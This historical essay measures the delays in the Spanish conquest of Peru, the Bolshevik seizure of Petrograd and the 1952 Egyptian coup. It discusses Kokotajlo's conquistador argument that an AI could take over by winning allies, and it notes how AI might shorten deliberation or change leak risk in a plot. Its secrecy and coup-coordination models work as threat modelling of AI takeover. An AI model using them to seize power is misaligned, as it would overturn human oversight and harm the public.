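Atahualpa had known for weeks that the Spaniards were coming. He sent them envoys and food and left a mountain pass undefended, though Xeres and colleagues thought a few men could have held it against a great army. The Spaniards entered Cajamarca on the afternoon of 15 November and saw Atahualpa's camp of at least 30,000 men a league away.

Pizarro invited Atahualpa to visit him in the town square and hid his men in the surrounding buildings. The next day Atahualpa stopped on the plain outside. Near sunset Pizarro sent a Spaniard to ask him to come before dark, and he came. The Spaniards killed about 2,000 people and captured Atahualpa, and Xeres reports that no Inca raised a weapon against them. The plan depended on Atahualpa's decision to enter the square, which Pizarro could encourage but not make, and Pizarro waited one day for it.

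Atahualpa offered to fill a room once with gold and twice with silver within two months. By his own estimates, most of that time would go to travel. Relay runners could carry a message to Cuzco in five days, a man walking all the way needed fifteen, and a porter with a load needed forty. Sending an order by runner and carrying the gold back would therefore take 45 days, and an instant message would have saved only five of them.

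The treasure came in more slowly than promised, and the Spaniards began melting it down only on 3 May. They had reason to wait, because they served without pay and the ransom was their reward. Pizarro also wanted more men before he moved. Almagro arrived with them in February 1533 according to the chronology in Xeres and colleagues, though many modern accounts say mid-April. Either way, at least a hundred days passed between his arrival and Atahualpa's death, so the shortage of men cannot explain the full length of this stage.

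After the gold was collected, Pizarro declared the ransom settled but announced that he would hold Atahualpa until more Spaniards came, according to *An Account of the Conquest of Peru* (Sancho, 1917), a translation of a report by another of Pizarro's secretaries. Reports then spread that an army from Quito was coming to rescue Atahualpa. After a debate among the officers, the Spaniards strangled him. Sancho wrote partly to defend Pizarro before the king, so his evidence for the rescue plot deserves suspicion. Modern accounts usually date the execution to 26 July, while some older histories give 29 August. The later date would lengthen the ransom stage by 34 days and shorten the march to Cuzco by the same amount.

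Pizarro quickly had a brother of Atahualpa crowned, on the grounds that without a single ruler every lord would go his own way. The ceremonies took only days, and about fifty chiefs helped raise the Spanish royal standard. The new emperor soon died. On 15 November 1533 Pizarro entered Cuzco, where he installed another of Atahualpa's brothers, Manco, as emperor.

### Would an earlier arrival have met a united empire?

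Travel alone would have taken about 160 days, assuming two months to cross the Atlantic, about five weeks by sea from Panama to Tumbez, a month of marching to Cajamarca and forty days from there to Cuzco. Most of the other 1,400 or so days went to assembling men, horses and money and getting permission. Distance slowed each of these too; for example, a ship that fetched thirty soldiers had to sail the coast in both directions.

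If Pizarro had had everything ready in July 1529, he could thus have reached Cajamarca before the end of that year. But he might have found the empire in a different political situation. The emperor Huayna Capac had died in the 1520s, probably of smallpox that had spread ahead of the Spaniards. His sons Huáscar and Atahualpa later fought over the succession, and Atahualpa's generals captured Huáscar only shortly before the Spaniards actually reached Cajamarca.

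The dates of this war are uncertain. Atahualpa told his captors that he and his brother had kept the peace for seven years and that the fighting had begun a little over a year earlier, or about the autumn of 1531. Many modern accounts put Huayna Capac's death around 1528 and the start of the quarrel soon after. If Atahualpa's dates are right, an expedition in late 1529 would have found the brothers at peace, each ruling his own part of the empire. It might have arrived early in the war if the modern accounts are right.

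The war helped Pizarro by bringing Atahualpa south to Cajamarca and leaving him confident after a victory. It had also made enemies for Atahualpa. A chief near the coast told the Spaniards that Atahualpa had killed 4,000 of the chief's 5,000 people, and the Cañari, whose lands Atahualpa's army had devastated, later fought on the Spanish side. Other allies, such as the Huanca, resented Inca rule itself and might have joined an invader even without the war.

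The capture could have worked without the civil war, because an emperor at peace might still have walked into the square. Taking Cuzco would have been harder, because a united army and court could have chosen a new emperor and kept fighting. If Pizarro needed the war, he spent about 840 days after Toledo waiting for it, but he didn't notice because his own progress was slow.

### Holding the country

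Pizarro did not securely control even Cuzco. Manco rebelled and besieged the city from 6 May 1536, 903 days after the Spaniards entered it. His forces also attacked Lima, the new Spanish capital, and, according to Kokotajlo, wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The defenders of Cuzco survived with the help of Andean allies, including some of Manco's relatives. The siege ended in March 1537.

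Pizarro seized Atahualpa in one evening, and because the Inca state obeyed one man, he could briefly give orders through him. Atahualpa told Pizarro that no warrior in the land would move without the emperor's permission. But that authority came with the position, and a later emperor could use it against the Spaniards. Later cases, such as the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, also show a gap between capturing a ruler and controlling a country.

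March 1537 is a reasonable date for settled Spanish control, about 2,775 days after the Toledo agreement. Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, a remote region north-west of Cuzco, where an independent Inca state lasted until 1572 but had little chance of retaking the country. If it did have a chance, the conquest took 43 years, from 1529 to 1572. Pizarro's own position was less secure than Spain's. Almagro seized Cuzco from Pizarro's brothers in 1537, and Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro in 1541.

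| Kind of delay | Days, if Pizarro did not need the Inca war | Days, if he did |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser's delay, mostly recruiting and transport | 1,445–1,572 | 603–730 |
| Opponent wait | 1 | About 843 |
| Weather wait | 0–120 | 0–120 |
| Acceptance wait before Cuzco | 0–7 | 0–7 |
| Acceptance wait after Cuzco | About 1,202 | About 1,202 |

Organiser's delay therefore took between 22% and 57% of the time to settled control. The last row counts as acceptance wait because Manco and much of the Inca elite first accepted Spanish rule and then rejected it. Better behaviour by the Spanish might have shortened this wait, since one of Manco's grievances was that Pizarro's brother Gonzalo had taken Manco's wife.

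### Kokotajlo's argument from the conquistadors

Kokotajlo compares Pizarro with Cortés and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. All three commanded small forces, knew little about the places they attacked and quarrelled with other Europeans. Their technology was better than their opponents', but Kokotajlo thinks the advantage was too small to explain their success. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He suggests that success also required skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience of earlier conquests.

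Kokotajlo was arguing against the idea that an AI starting with few resources would need godlike abilities to take over because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as persuading people to obey. A conqueror wins one fight, gains allies, and uses them in the next. People join partly because they expect others to join too. On this view, an AI would not have to defeat everyone at once, and it might not need any new weapons.

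The main objection, raised by Matthew Barnett and others, was that Old World epidemics had wrecked the American empires and that technology and cunning mattered much less. They argued that a society that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command and stop working altogether. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat limiting his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

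Kokotajlo replied that plague played no part in Afonso's success, and that even an empire reduced by 90% would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. He also thought the deaths before Pizarro's arrival were closer to half the population. The disagreement depends on whether the Inca state was still functioning in 1532. Spanish eyewitnesses described guarded toll bridges, storehouses packed to the roof with cloth, and a large, disciplined army, which supports Kokotajlo's view that the state had not collapsed. But the epidemic probably killed the emperor and his chosen heir, and so helped to cause the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Disease may have mattered more by dividing the rulers than by reducing the number of soldiers.

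Another difficulty is that the Spanish relied on native allies. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés attacked the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors, so "a small force" describes only the leadership. Kokotajlo accepts this and treats it as evidence for his diplomatic account, but it means the method works only where people are ready to change sides.

It is also doubtful that the Spaniards' advantage was modest. Some military historians think that horses, steel and disciplined formations gave Europeans an overwhelming lead in open battle. Kokotajlo replies that many Spaniards in Mexico swapped metal armour for Aztec cloth armour and that Cortés came close to destruction several times. At Cajamarca, though, the Spaniards' only injuries were slight wounds to Pizarro's hand and to one horse. This was an ambush, so it is weak evidence of how they would have done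 against an army that was ready for them.

When an audience member asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered the Americas and starved. Pizarro's first voyages nearly ended the same way. Histories of successful conquests omit most such expeditions.

The argument is about how much strength a conqueror needs, but it also implies a delay that Kokotajlo does not work out. A force strong enough to beat everyone can attack whenever it is ready, while a weaker one may have to wait years for its opponent to be divided. Kokotajlo answered the critics partly by saying that civil wars and other disruptions are common. By Atahualpa's account, the brothers were at peace for seven years and at war for about one, so an invader arriving at a random moment in that period would have had roughly a one-in-eight chance of finding them at war.

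## The Bolshevik seizure of Petrograd, September–October 1917

The Bolsheviks finished overthrowing the Russian government in October 1917, six weeks after their leader, Vladimir Lenin, told them to seize power. Distance had delayed Pizarro by years, but most of the Bolshevik leaders lived in one city and could telephone each other. They spent much of the six weeks arguing about whether to act and when, and many of their letters and minutes survive.

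A Provisional Government had ruled Russia since the fall of Tsar Nicholas II in February. The soviets, councils elected by workers and soldiers, operated alongside it. An uprising by Bolshevik supporters in Petrograd, the capital, failed in early July. Lenin went into hiding, and the government jailed many of his colleagues. In late August the Bolsheviks helped stop General Lavr Kornilov's attempted coup from the right, and soon afterwards they won control of the Petrograd and Moscow soviets.

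Dates are Old Style, thirteen days behind the Western calendar. The count starts on 14 September, by which time Lenin had finished two letters demanding an insurrection. Starting from the party's decision to stage one, on 10 October, would shorten the count to sixteen days.

| Old Style, 1917 | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 12–14 September | Lenin writes his two letters | 0 |
| 15 September | The Central Committee discusses them and does not act | 1 |
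| 29 September | Lenin offers to resign from the committee | 15 |
| 10 October | The committee votes for insurrection, 10 to 2 | 26 |
| 16 October | A larger meeting confirms the vote | 32 |
| 20 October | Original date of the Congress of Soviets | 36 |
| 22 October | The Petrograd Soviet's committee claims command of the garrison | 38 |
| 24 October | The government raids the Bolshevik press | 40 |
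| 25 October | The Congress of Soviets opens | 41 |
| 26 October | The Bolsheviks arrest the ministers, in the early hours | 42 |

### Letters, votes and a public quarrel

Lenin's first letter, *The Bolsheviks Must Assume Power* (published in 1921), argued that the party had the majority it needed in the two main cities and would lose its chance if the government surrendered Petrograd to the Germans. Lenin left the exact day to people in touch with the workers and soldiers. His second letter, *Marxism and Insurrection* (also 1921), explained that a seizure in July would have failed because the Bolsheviks lacked a majority among the workers and soldiers of Petrograd and Moscow, and because the army and provinces would have marched against them. Lenin thought both things had since changed, and he wanted a headquarters for the rising set up "without losing a single moment".

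The Central Committee, the party's leadership, discussed the letters on 15 September. It voted six to four, with six abstentions, to keep only one copy of them. Lev Kamenev, who thought a socialist revolution premature, proposed a resolution against Lenin's plan, but it was defeated, so the committee had neither accepted the plan nor formally rejected it. The committee continued to take part in the Democratic Conference, a meeting of parties and public bodies that it hoped would produce an all-socialist government. When the conference failed, the soviets' national executive, at the Bolsheviks' urging, called a Congress of Soviets for 20 October to decide who should govern.

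Lenin thought it "utter idiocy" to wait for the congress. In an article of 29 September, reprinted in Daniels's *The Russian Revolution* (1972), he warned that the government would have Cossack troops ready for any rising whose date was announced in advance. He also complained that the committee had ignored his letters and that the party newspaper was cutting criticism out of his articles, and he offered to resign.

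Lenin was still a member of the Central Committee on 10 October, when he attended in person for the first time since July. According to the minutes, *Meeting of the Central Committee* (Lenin 1922), he said that a lot of time had apparently been lost already. After arguing all night, the committee voted 10 to 2 to put an armed uprising "on the order of the day". The Soviet editors of the minutes add that Leon Trotsky, who chaired the Petrograd Soviet, abstained. This conflicts with Rabinowitch (2010), who writes that twelve members took part and all but Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev voted in favour. The party had planned an emergency congress for 17 October to settle its aims, but it never met.

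Kamenev and Zinoviev sent a letter of protest to the main party committees. They accepted that most workers and many soldiers supported the party but doubted that anyone else did. They expected to win a third or more of the seats in the Constituent Assembly, the national parliament Russians were about to elect, and thought the party was strong enough to stop anyone from blocking the Assembly. They argued that a defeat now would be far worse than the one in July. The newspapers reported the letter the following week, and Lenin called the two men strike-breakers. The leak probably did little harm, because the press had been discussing a Bolshevik rising before they wrote.

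On 16 October a larger meeting gave Lenin a second large majority, by 19 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions, according to Project 1917. The resolution, recorded in the *Meeting* minutes (Lenin 1922), called for energetic preparations but left the date and method to the Central Committee and the Soviet.

### Before the congress or with it

Most of those who wanted a rising disagreed about the role of the Congress of Soviets. Lenin wanted to overthrow the government before the congress opened. On about 17 October he told leaders of the Military Organisation, the party's branch for work among soldiers, that the congress should face an accomplished fact, whoever its delegates were. Trotsky wanted to act through the soviets and have the congress take power in its own name. Workers and soldiers trusted the soviets more than any party, so the change would look like a transfer of power. William of Orange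 had needed a Convention for much the same reason, though he summoned it after he had won.

The Bolshevik leaders also disagreed about who would govern. Rabinowitch argues that Lenin's main purpose was to stop the congress from forming a coalition in which moderate socialists had real influence. Most of the arriving delegates seemed ready to form one, but that readiness disappeared after the fighting on 25 October. Even the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, the Bolsheviks' closest allies, at first refused to join the government. Lenin got an all-Bolshevik cabinet by acting about a day before the congress could decide.

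Trotsky's intentions are harder to establish. On the evening of 24 October he told the Petrograd Soviet that its task was to deliver its armed strength to the congress intact. After the victory he suggested he had been hiding his plans, but Daniels thinks it more likely that he had meant what he said and later tried to correct the record. In his history of the revolution, Trotsky writes that an attacker almost always has an interest in "seeming on the defensive", which is true but doesn't show what he was planning that evening.

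The congress opened five days late because the moderate socialists who ran the national executive postponed it. The delay helped the Bolsheviks a great deal, because the Military Revolutionary Committee, through which the Petrograd Soviet took over the garrison, first met only on 20 October. If the congress had opened that day, as planned, it would have had very little organised force behind it.

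### Winning the garrison

The government gave the Bolsheviks an opportunity by announcing that it would send most of the Petrograd garrison to the front, where the soldiers did not want to go. On 9 October moderate socialists in the Soviet proposed a committee to help defend the city against the Germans, and the Bolsheviks surprised them by agreeing. Because the committee could question whether the troop transfer was necessary, it could also dispute the army's orders.

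In the passages of his history that Daniels reprints, Trotsky describes how carefully the Bolsheviks disguised the committee's purpose. They put a young Left Socialist Revolutionary, Lazimir, in charge of drafting its rules, and the wording could refer to either defending the capital or taking it over. The soldiers' section of the Soviet approved the rules by 283 votes to 1, with 23 abstentions. Commissars then went to the regiments and arsenals, and one commissar held back 10,000 rifles bound for the Don region. On 22 October the committee told soldiers to disregard any order it had not signed.

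The party could hardly have done this in its own name. On 15 October its Petrograd committee heard reports from the city's districts, and many were discouraging. One district had 84 rifles and another had 50, though the Obukhov factory reported 500 rifles, a machine gun and an armoured car. The delegate from the Moscow district said the masses would rise if the Soviet called them, but very few would rise for the party. Another delegate thought his workers would resist a counter-revolutionary attack but would hardly answer a call to insurrection. Vladimir Nevsky, of the Military Organisation, expected the whole garrison to come out for the Soviet but worried about the provinces and the railways.

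About two days later, Nevsky and his colleague Nikolai Podvoisky asked Lenin for another ten to fifteen days to put the question to each regiment and make technical preparations. Lenin refused because the government would use the time too. The fleet could offer only two or three torpedo boats and about three thousand men. These details come from memoirs published years later, but they agree with the minutes of 15 October.

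### The raid and the seizure

At 5:30 a.m. on 24 October, officer cadets acting for Alexander Kerensky, the head of the government, closed the Bolshevik printing plant. This allowed the Military Revolutionary Committee to call out its troops to defend the revolution. The Central Committee met that day and assigned members to handle the railways, the post and telegraph, and food supplies. Its minutes contain little else resembling a plan of attack.

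The city changed hands with very little fighting. Stanislav Pestkovsky, whom the committee sent to take over the telegraph office, arrived with one companion and no revolver. None of its three thousand employees was a Bolshevik, but he was able to take it over because the regiment on guard already supported the Soviet. In the evening the government's own consultative assembly passed, by 123 votes to 102, a motion that amounted to no confidence in Kerensky.

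Lenin reached the Soviet's headquarters that night. Rabinowitch and Daniels both see the operation as more openly offensive after he arrived. On 25 October the Bolsheviks declared the government overthrown, and early on the 26th they arrested its ministers in the Winter Palace. The raid probably brought the seizure forward by a day at most, since the congress was about to open anyway. It mattered more as a pretext, because it let people who would not have joined a Bolshevik attack help defend the Soviet.

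### What Lenin's hiding place cost

Lenin spent 111 days underground by Trotsky's count, from 6 July to 25 October. His letters travelled fairly quickly. The committee discussed the letters he wrote from Helsinki between 12 and 14 September on the 15th, a delay of one to three days. He could also write to others when the committee ignored him, as he did on 27 September to Ivar Smilga, a Bolshevik leader in Finland (Cliff, *Towards the insurrection*).

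Lenin's absence from Petrograd hindered him more than delays in the post did. He moved there at the end of September, according to Rabinowitch, or by 7 October at the latest, according to Daniels. Within about ten days of arriving, he won in person a vote that he had failed to win through almost four weeks of letters. He also had to judge the soldiers' mood from a distance, while his colleagues heard about it daily. On the evening of 24 October, he was still writing to demand the government's arrest that night, although the Soviet's forces already held much of the city. Some Soviet scholars later doubted that anyone delivered the letter.

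With better communications, Lenin might have persuaded the committee in September, but this would have helped him only if a September rising could have succeeded.

### Were the six weeks wasted?

Cliff (1975), a Marxist writer who sides with Lenin, blames the delay on the Central Committee's "routinism" and argues that waiting depressed Petrograd's workers and made them doubt the Bolsheviks. The district reports of 15 October do show low spirits, but one delegate attributed them to layoffs, which conflict within the party could not have caused.

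Rabinowitch has often considered whether the Bolsheviks could have taken power in mid-September, and each time concluded that an attempt would have ended in a worse defeat than the one in July. On this view, the leaders in Petrograd understood the limits of their support better than Lenin did. They also risked facing troops from the nearby northern front if they pushed the soviets aside. Their caution gave them time to win over the garrison and to present the seizure as self-defence.

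Daniels gives the leaders less credit, describing them as divided, improvising and slow to prepare, with no detailed plan for an offensive until the government struck. Rabinowitch (1976), in the Swedish translation *Bolsjevikerna kommer till makten*, objects that Daniels portrays October as a muddle between two equally indecisive sides and neglects what workers and soldiers were doing. The two historians agree that the party did not launch its own attack before 24 October, but disagree about how far its leaders had good reasons to hold back.

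Lenin predicted that delay would bring the surrender of Petrograd or a separate peace between Britain and Germany, but neither happened in those six weeks. He was right that an advertised date would give the government time to call in troops. But according to the Military Revolutionary Committee, cadets at Oranienbaum and shock troops at Tsarskoe Selo refused to move when the government called them. In the earlier calculation about waiting, Lenin overestimated h, the risk of losing the opportunity, while q, the chance of success, was rising.

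Most of the delay therefore seems to have been useful, even if the committee did not plan it. Faster debate, even at an AI's speed, would not have given the garrison a reason to rebel before the government threatened to send it to the front. The Soviet probably still lost some time by taking eleven days, from 9 to 20 October, to turn a proposal into a working committee, although Trotsky points out that agitation in the regiments continued throughout.

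Neither historian names the first day a rising could have succeeded. The right-hand column below uses 9 October, when the Soviet took up the threat to the garrison, and counts the next thirteen days as recruiting. The middle column is based on the assumption that Lenin was right that a rising could have succeeded in September, and includes up to the fifteen days of preparation that the Military Organisation wanted.

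| Kind of delay | Days, if a September rising could have worked | Days, if it needed the garrison and public cover |
|---|---|---|
| Message delay | 1 | 0 |
| Deliberation delay | 24–39 | 0 |
| Recruiting delay | 0–15 | 13 |
| Transport (moving forces within the city) | 2 | 2 |
| Opponent wait | 0 | 25 |
| Acceptance wait | 0 | 2 |
| **Total to control of Petrograd** | **42** | **42** |

Deliberation counts as zero in the right-hand column because the committee argued while it still lacked the soldiers it needed. If the Bolsheviks also needed the congress as cover, even faster recruiting would have saved very little time, because the moderate socialists controlled when the congress opened.

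### After Petrograd

After taking the capital, the Bolsheviks still did not control Russia. In September Lenin had said that only a Bolshevik government could guarantee the Constituent Assembly, but on 10 October he told the Central Committee that the Assembly would "obviously not be on our side". The elections went ahead in November, and the Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the seats. Kamenev and Zinoviev had hoped for more, but they had correctly predicted that most peasants would vote for the Socialist Revolutionaries. The Assembly met on 5 January 1918, and the Bolsheviks closed it the next morning.

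Daniels treats that closure as the basic consolidation of Bolshevik rule, which would make the seizure 114 days long. But a civil war followed, in which foreign armies intervened, and for a time the Bolsheviks could have lost. The last major army of the Whites, their main opponents, left Crimea in November 1920. If that date marks settled control, the seizure took about 1,146 days, and the six weeks before the ministers' arrest were less than 4% of it. Fighting in the Far East went on until 1922.

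## The Free Officers' coup in Egypt, 1949–1954

On the night of 22–23 July 1952, a secret group of Egyptian army officers who called themselves the Free Officers overthrew the government of King Farouk after about three years of preparation. Unlike the Bolsheviks, who had won over soldiers at public meetings, they had to recruit one man at a time inside the army, where a single wrong choice could put them all in prison.

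Egypt had an elected parliament, but the king could dissolve it and dismiss cabinets. Britain kept troops along the Suez Canal, and in 1942 British soldiers had surrounded the palace to make King Farouk change his prime minister. In 1948 Egypt went to war with Israel and lost. The CIA's *The Military Coup in Egypt* (1952), a note dated the day of the coup, traces the officers' anger to an arms scandal during that war. Farouk removed two top generals over the scandal, then quietly reinstated them when it died down.

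The count starts in June 1949, when Gamal Abdel Nasser, a 31-year-old officer, secretly founded the Free Officers in his Cairo house, according to the Egyptian Presidency's *Gamal Abdel Nasser*. Other accounts put the first cell of five officers in July or September. Nasser and his friends had talked about toppling the monarchy since the late 1930s, but the first known order to plan a takeover came in May 1952. Starting the count then would cut the time to the coup from 1,134 days to 69. Dates given only by month are counted as the 15th, as in the Peruvian timeline.

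| Date | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| June 1949 | Nasser founds the group | 0 |
| 11 October 1951 | The government cancels its treaty with Britain | 848 |
| January 1952 | The officers' candidate wins the Officers' Club election | About 944 |
| 26 January 1952 | Rioters burn central Cairo | 955 |
| May 1952 | Nasser orders a plan for a takeover | About 1,065 |
| 16 July 1952 | The king dissolves the club's board | 1,127 |
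| 23 July 1952 | The officers take Cairo | 1,134 |
| 26 July 1952 | The king abdicates and leaves | 1,137 |
| 18 June 1953 | Egypt becomes a republic | 1,464 |
| 25 February 1954 | President Naguib resigns, but soon returns | 1,716 |
| 14 November 1954 | Nasser removes Naguib for good | 1,978 |

### Building a network

Nasser relied heavily on Abdel Hakim Amer, a friend from the military academy, to find recruits. Amer looked for sympathetic officers in each branch of the armed forces and gave Nasser a complete file on each. Members swore secrecy with one hand on the Quran and the other on a revolver. The founding committee grew to fourteen men, with links to groups as different as the Muslim Brotherhood and the communists.

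By about 1950 the organisation had some ninety members. Khaled Mohieddin, who sat on the committee, recalled that only Nasser knew them all and where each belonged. Members worked in small cells, so an officer who talked could betray only the few people he knew. Nasser still thought the group too weak to move against the government, and for nearly two years it did little except recruit and circulate underground bulletins.

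The authorities had suspicions from the start. In 1949 Prime Minister Ibrahim Abdel Hadi summoned Nasser and questioned him about a secret group of officers. Nasser denied everything, and Abdel Hadi let him go, partly because he was reluctant to take harsh measures against the army in front of its chief of staff. The interview led Nasser to move faster.

### Why trust takes time

Each recruit makes a conspiracy stronger but is also one more person who might give it away. Suppose every member has the same probability p of exposing the plot in any month, whatever the others do. If N members have to keep the secret for t months, the chance that it survives is

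S = (1 − p)^(N × t).

If each of 100 members has a 0.5% chance of revealing the plot in any given month, the plot has about a 61% chance of staying secret for one month and about a 5% chance of staying secret for six.

Fifty people keeping a secret for a year run the same risk as a hundred keeping it for six months, because the risk depends on the number of people (N) multiplied by the time (t). Vetting lengthens t, so it helps only if it reduces p, the chance that a recruit talks in a given period, by a larger factor. If vetting doubles the time and halves p, the plot is no safer than before. Some of this time is hard to cut, because people show they can keep a secret mainly by passing up chances to reveal it. An organiser using AI systems instead of human recruits might face a very different p.

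If each of the ninety Free Officers had a 0.5% chance of leaking the plot in any month, the chance that none of them would leak it in thirty months was about one in 750,000. For an even chance, the monthly risk per officer would have had to be about 0.026%. The officers may have been unusually discreet, but Nasser's interview with the prime minister suggests another explanation, which is that a government afraid of its own army may hear about a plot and still do nothing. The formula leaves out this possibility because it treats every leak as fatal.

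Nobody can observe p directly, so Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it from three secrets that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee experiment, which left Black men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the smallest p consistent with this. The estimates ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million per person per year. Using the lowest, Grimes calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure. Grimes's main aim was to test popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked Moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak.

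Grimes's equation differs slightly from the one above. The chance of exposure after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The two give nearly the same answer for small groups. But φ can never exceed one expected leak a year, so even a plot with ten million members would have a 37% chance of surviving its first year, which is hard to believe. A few weeks after publication, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, also acknowledged that the original equation was right only if the number of conspirators stayed constant. The corrected version adds up the risk as membership changes, which is necessary for a growing group like Nasser's.

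The estimate of p is weaker than the equation. Grimes concedes that studying only exposed secrets may make p look too high, since the best-kept secrets are missing. But he also counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing about PRISM, which makes p look too low. He expects the true p to be higher than his estimate for most conspiracies, but three cases can't settle this. Tuskegee is also an odd choice, because the researchers published their results in medical journals for decades.

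*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper that restates the model, also assumes that the process is memoryless, meaning that a man who has kept quiet for three years is exactly as likely to talk tomorrow as one who joined this morning. If that were true, Amer's files would still have helped Nasser choose recruits, but a member's years of loyalty would have given him no evidence about whether that member would talk later.

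For ninety people over two and a half years, Grimes's lowest estimate of the yearly chance that any one member exposes the group gives a 0.1% chance of exposure, and his highest gives about 5%. Yet a prime minister questioned Nasser in the group's first year, and in May 1952 Nasser heard that the king had the members' names. One likely reason for the mismatch is that Grimes counted only leaks from inside, while a government that fears a coup also searches for plotters.

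### From the Officers' Club to the coup

In October 1951 the government of the Wafd, Egypt's largest party, cancelled the treaty that allowed British troops to stay. It also sponsored guerrilla attacks on them. The popularity of both moves put pressure on Nasser to act. In January 1952 he and a colleague fired at the car of Hussein Sirri Amer, a royalist general, but wounded a woman passing by. Nasser then gave up assassination, and later recalled that her cries had haunted him.

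The officers had more success with an election. Farouk wanted Sirri Amer to be president of the Officers' Club, a mostly ceremonial post, and the Free Officers put up General Mohamed Naguib, a popular veteran of the 1948 war. Naguib won easily. The result showed officers who disliked the king how many of their colleagues agreed with them, which they could only guess before.

On 25 January 1952 British troops attacked a police station in Ismailia, on the canal, and killed about fifty Egyptian policemen. Rioters burned some 750 buildings in Cairo the next day. Farouk dismissed the Wafd government on the 27th, and its three successors under Ali Maher, Naguib al-Hilali and Hussein Sirri all fell within six months.

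When Nasser heard in May that Farouk planned to arrest the group, he told another member, Zakaria Mohieddin, to prepare a takeover. The officers planned it for early August. On 16 July, however, Farouk dissolved the club's elected board, and the officers moved the date forward by about two weeks because they expected arrest at any moment. Sirri tried to calm the army by proposing Naguib as minister of war. According to the CIA note, Farouk refused, but in other accounts Naguib turned the job down. Sirri resigned on 20 July, and Hilali returned with the king's brother-in-law as war minister. According to an article from the period on the Marxists Internet Archive, the officers' indignation peaked with this appointment. Farouk had provoked his opponents but left them able to act, as Kerensky had in Petrograd.

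The coup began with a mistake that ended up helping it. *Youssef Seddik* reports the historian Ahmed Hamroush's account that Nasser postponed the start to 1 a.m. on 23 July, but Colonel Youssef Seddik never heard about the change. Seddik had also learned that the palace knew of the plot, so he led his soldiers out early and arrested senior royalist officers. Anwar Sadat, the group's signals specialist, got back from Sinai that evening and took his family to the cinema. Keeping members ignorant of one another protected the plot for three years, but it also made last-minute changes hard to pass on.

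Elsewhere, an officer who had just arrested his commander answered the telephone, pretending to be him, and told headquarters that all was quiet. Naguib reached headquarters by 3 a.m., and at 7:30 Sadat read a statement on the radio on Naguib's behalf. Fewer than a hundred officers had carried out the coup. The army had grown to 982 officers after a 1936 treaty with Britain. If it still had at least that many in 1952, the plotters were at most about a tenth of its officers.

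### Why so few officers were enough

The political scientist Naunihal Singh disputes the common view, described in a review in Australian Outlook, that military leaders win coups through hard power. According to a review in Lawfare, he compares three models of a coup: a battle, which the stronger side wins; an election, which the more popular side wins; and a coordination game. In a coordination game, each officer mainly wants to end up on the same side as everyone else, because backing the loser can mean prison or death.

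A simplified version shows how this works. Let A be what an officer loses by joining a coup that fails, and B what he loses by resisting one that succeeds. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability q, he should join when qB is greater than (1 − q)A, which means when

q > A/(A + B).

If A is nine times B, he needs to be more than 90% sure that the coup will succeed. The formula does not include his own politics. Once a few officers come over, q rises for the rest, and a loyal army can switch its support to the new rulers within hours. If everyone expects the coup to fail, the same reasoning keeps them all loyal. Commanders in South Korea faced a similar choice in December 2024.

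The organisers therefore need enough people to make the result look settled, which may be far fewer than they need to defeat the army. Orbach (2017) compares this to a joke by the writer Northcote Parkinson about swaying a hesitant politician by surrounding him with your supporters until he thinks the vote is already decided. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces part of the argument to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, meaning something that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. A radio announcement can create common knowledge that a hundred private conversations with the same content may not.

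Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. It also examines several coups in Ghana and the failed Soviet coup of 1991. Singh finds that success correlates strongly with the plotters' ability to make their control look real and their victory inevitable. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* observes that nobody had analysed coups systematically in this way before, though the importance of coordination may seem obvious.

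The correlation is hard to interpret because plotters who really are winning can more easily look like winners. The interviews help because they show what officers thought they were doing, but the officers already knew who had won and may have misremembered how sure they were at the time.

Egypt fits the theory well. In his broadcast, Sadat spoke for the whole army, although most of its officers had done nothing. A CIA note from the same day attributed the coup to Naguib and did not mention Nasser. The theory also explains how the Free Officers avoided the worst of the secrecy problem, since they needed to recruit only ninety officers beforehand. With nine hundred, they would have run the same risk of exposure in three months as they ran in thirty months with ninety. They still needed officers in the right units, and finding them took time.

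### The king's departure and Naguib's fall

Farouk at first hoped to keep his throne. He confirmed Naguib as commander-in-chief that night, according to a news report reprinted in The Arabist's *That was then*. He also asked the United States for help, without success. By 25 July the army had occupied Alexandria, where he was staying. Some officers wanted to try or execute him, but Nasser and Naguib preferred exile. On 26 July Farouk abdicated in favour of his baby son and sailed for Italy.

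The Wafd party was still a possible rival. Caffery (1952), the American ambassador, reported on 7 August that the army had feared the party's power when the coup began but feared it much less once the coup had succeeded. In September the new government arrested 64 politicians, and in January 1953 it banned all political parties.

Nasser had put Naguib in front because he doubted that Egyptians would accept a lieutenant colonel as leader. Naguib's role made the coup more acceptable, but it also gave him a following of his own. He became president in June 1953 and drew closer to the Wafd and the Muslim Brotherhood, which made a return of the old parties possible. He resigned on 25 February 1954, after Nasser's colleagues had held an official meeting without him, and Nasser placed him under house arrest.

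Cavalry officers demanded Naguib's return the following night. In a telegram on 27 February, Caffery reported that Nasser told the officers the new rulers would respect the wishes of the Free Officers. Nasser then told other members that the cavalry was unhappy, and they surrounded its barracks. According to other accounts, Nasser gave way because he feared the cavalry. Huge crowds also came out for Naguib, and Nasser agreed to reinstate him, but waited until 4 March to do so. By then Nasser had given command of the armed forces to Amer.

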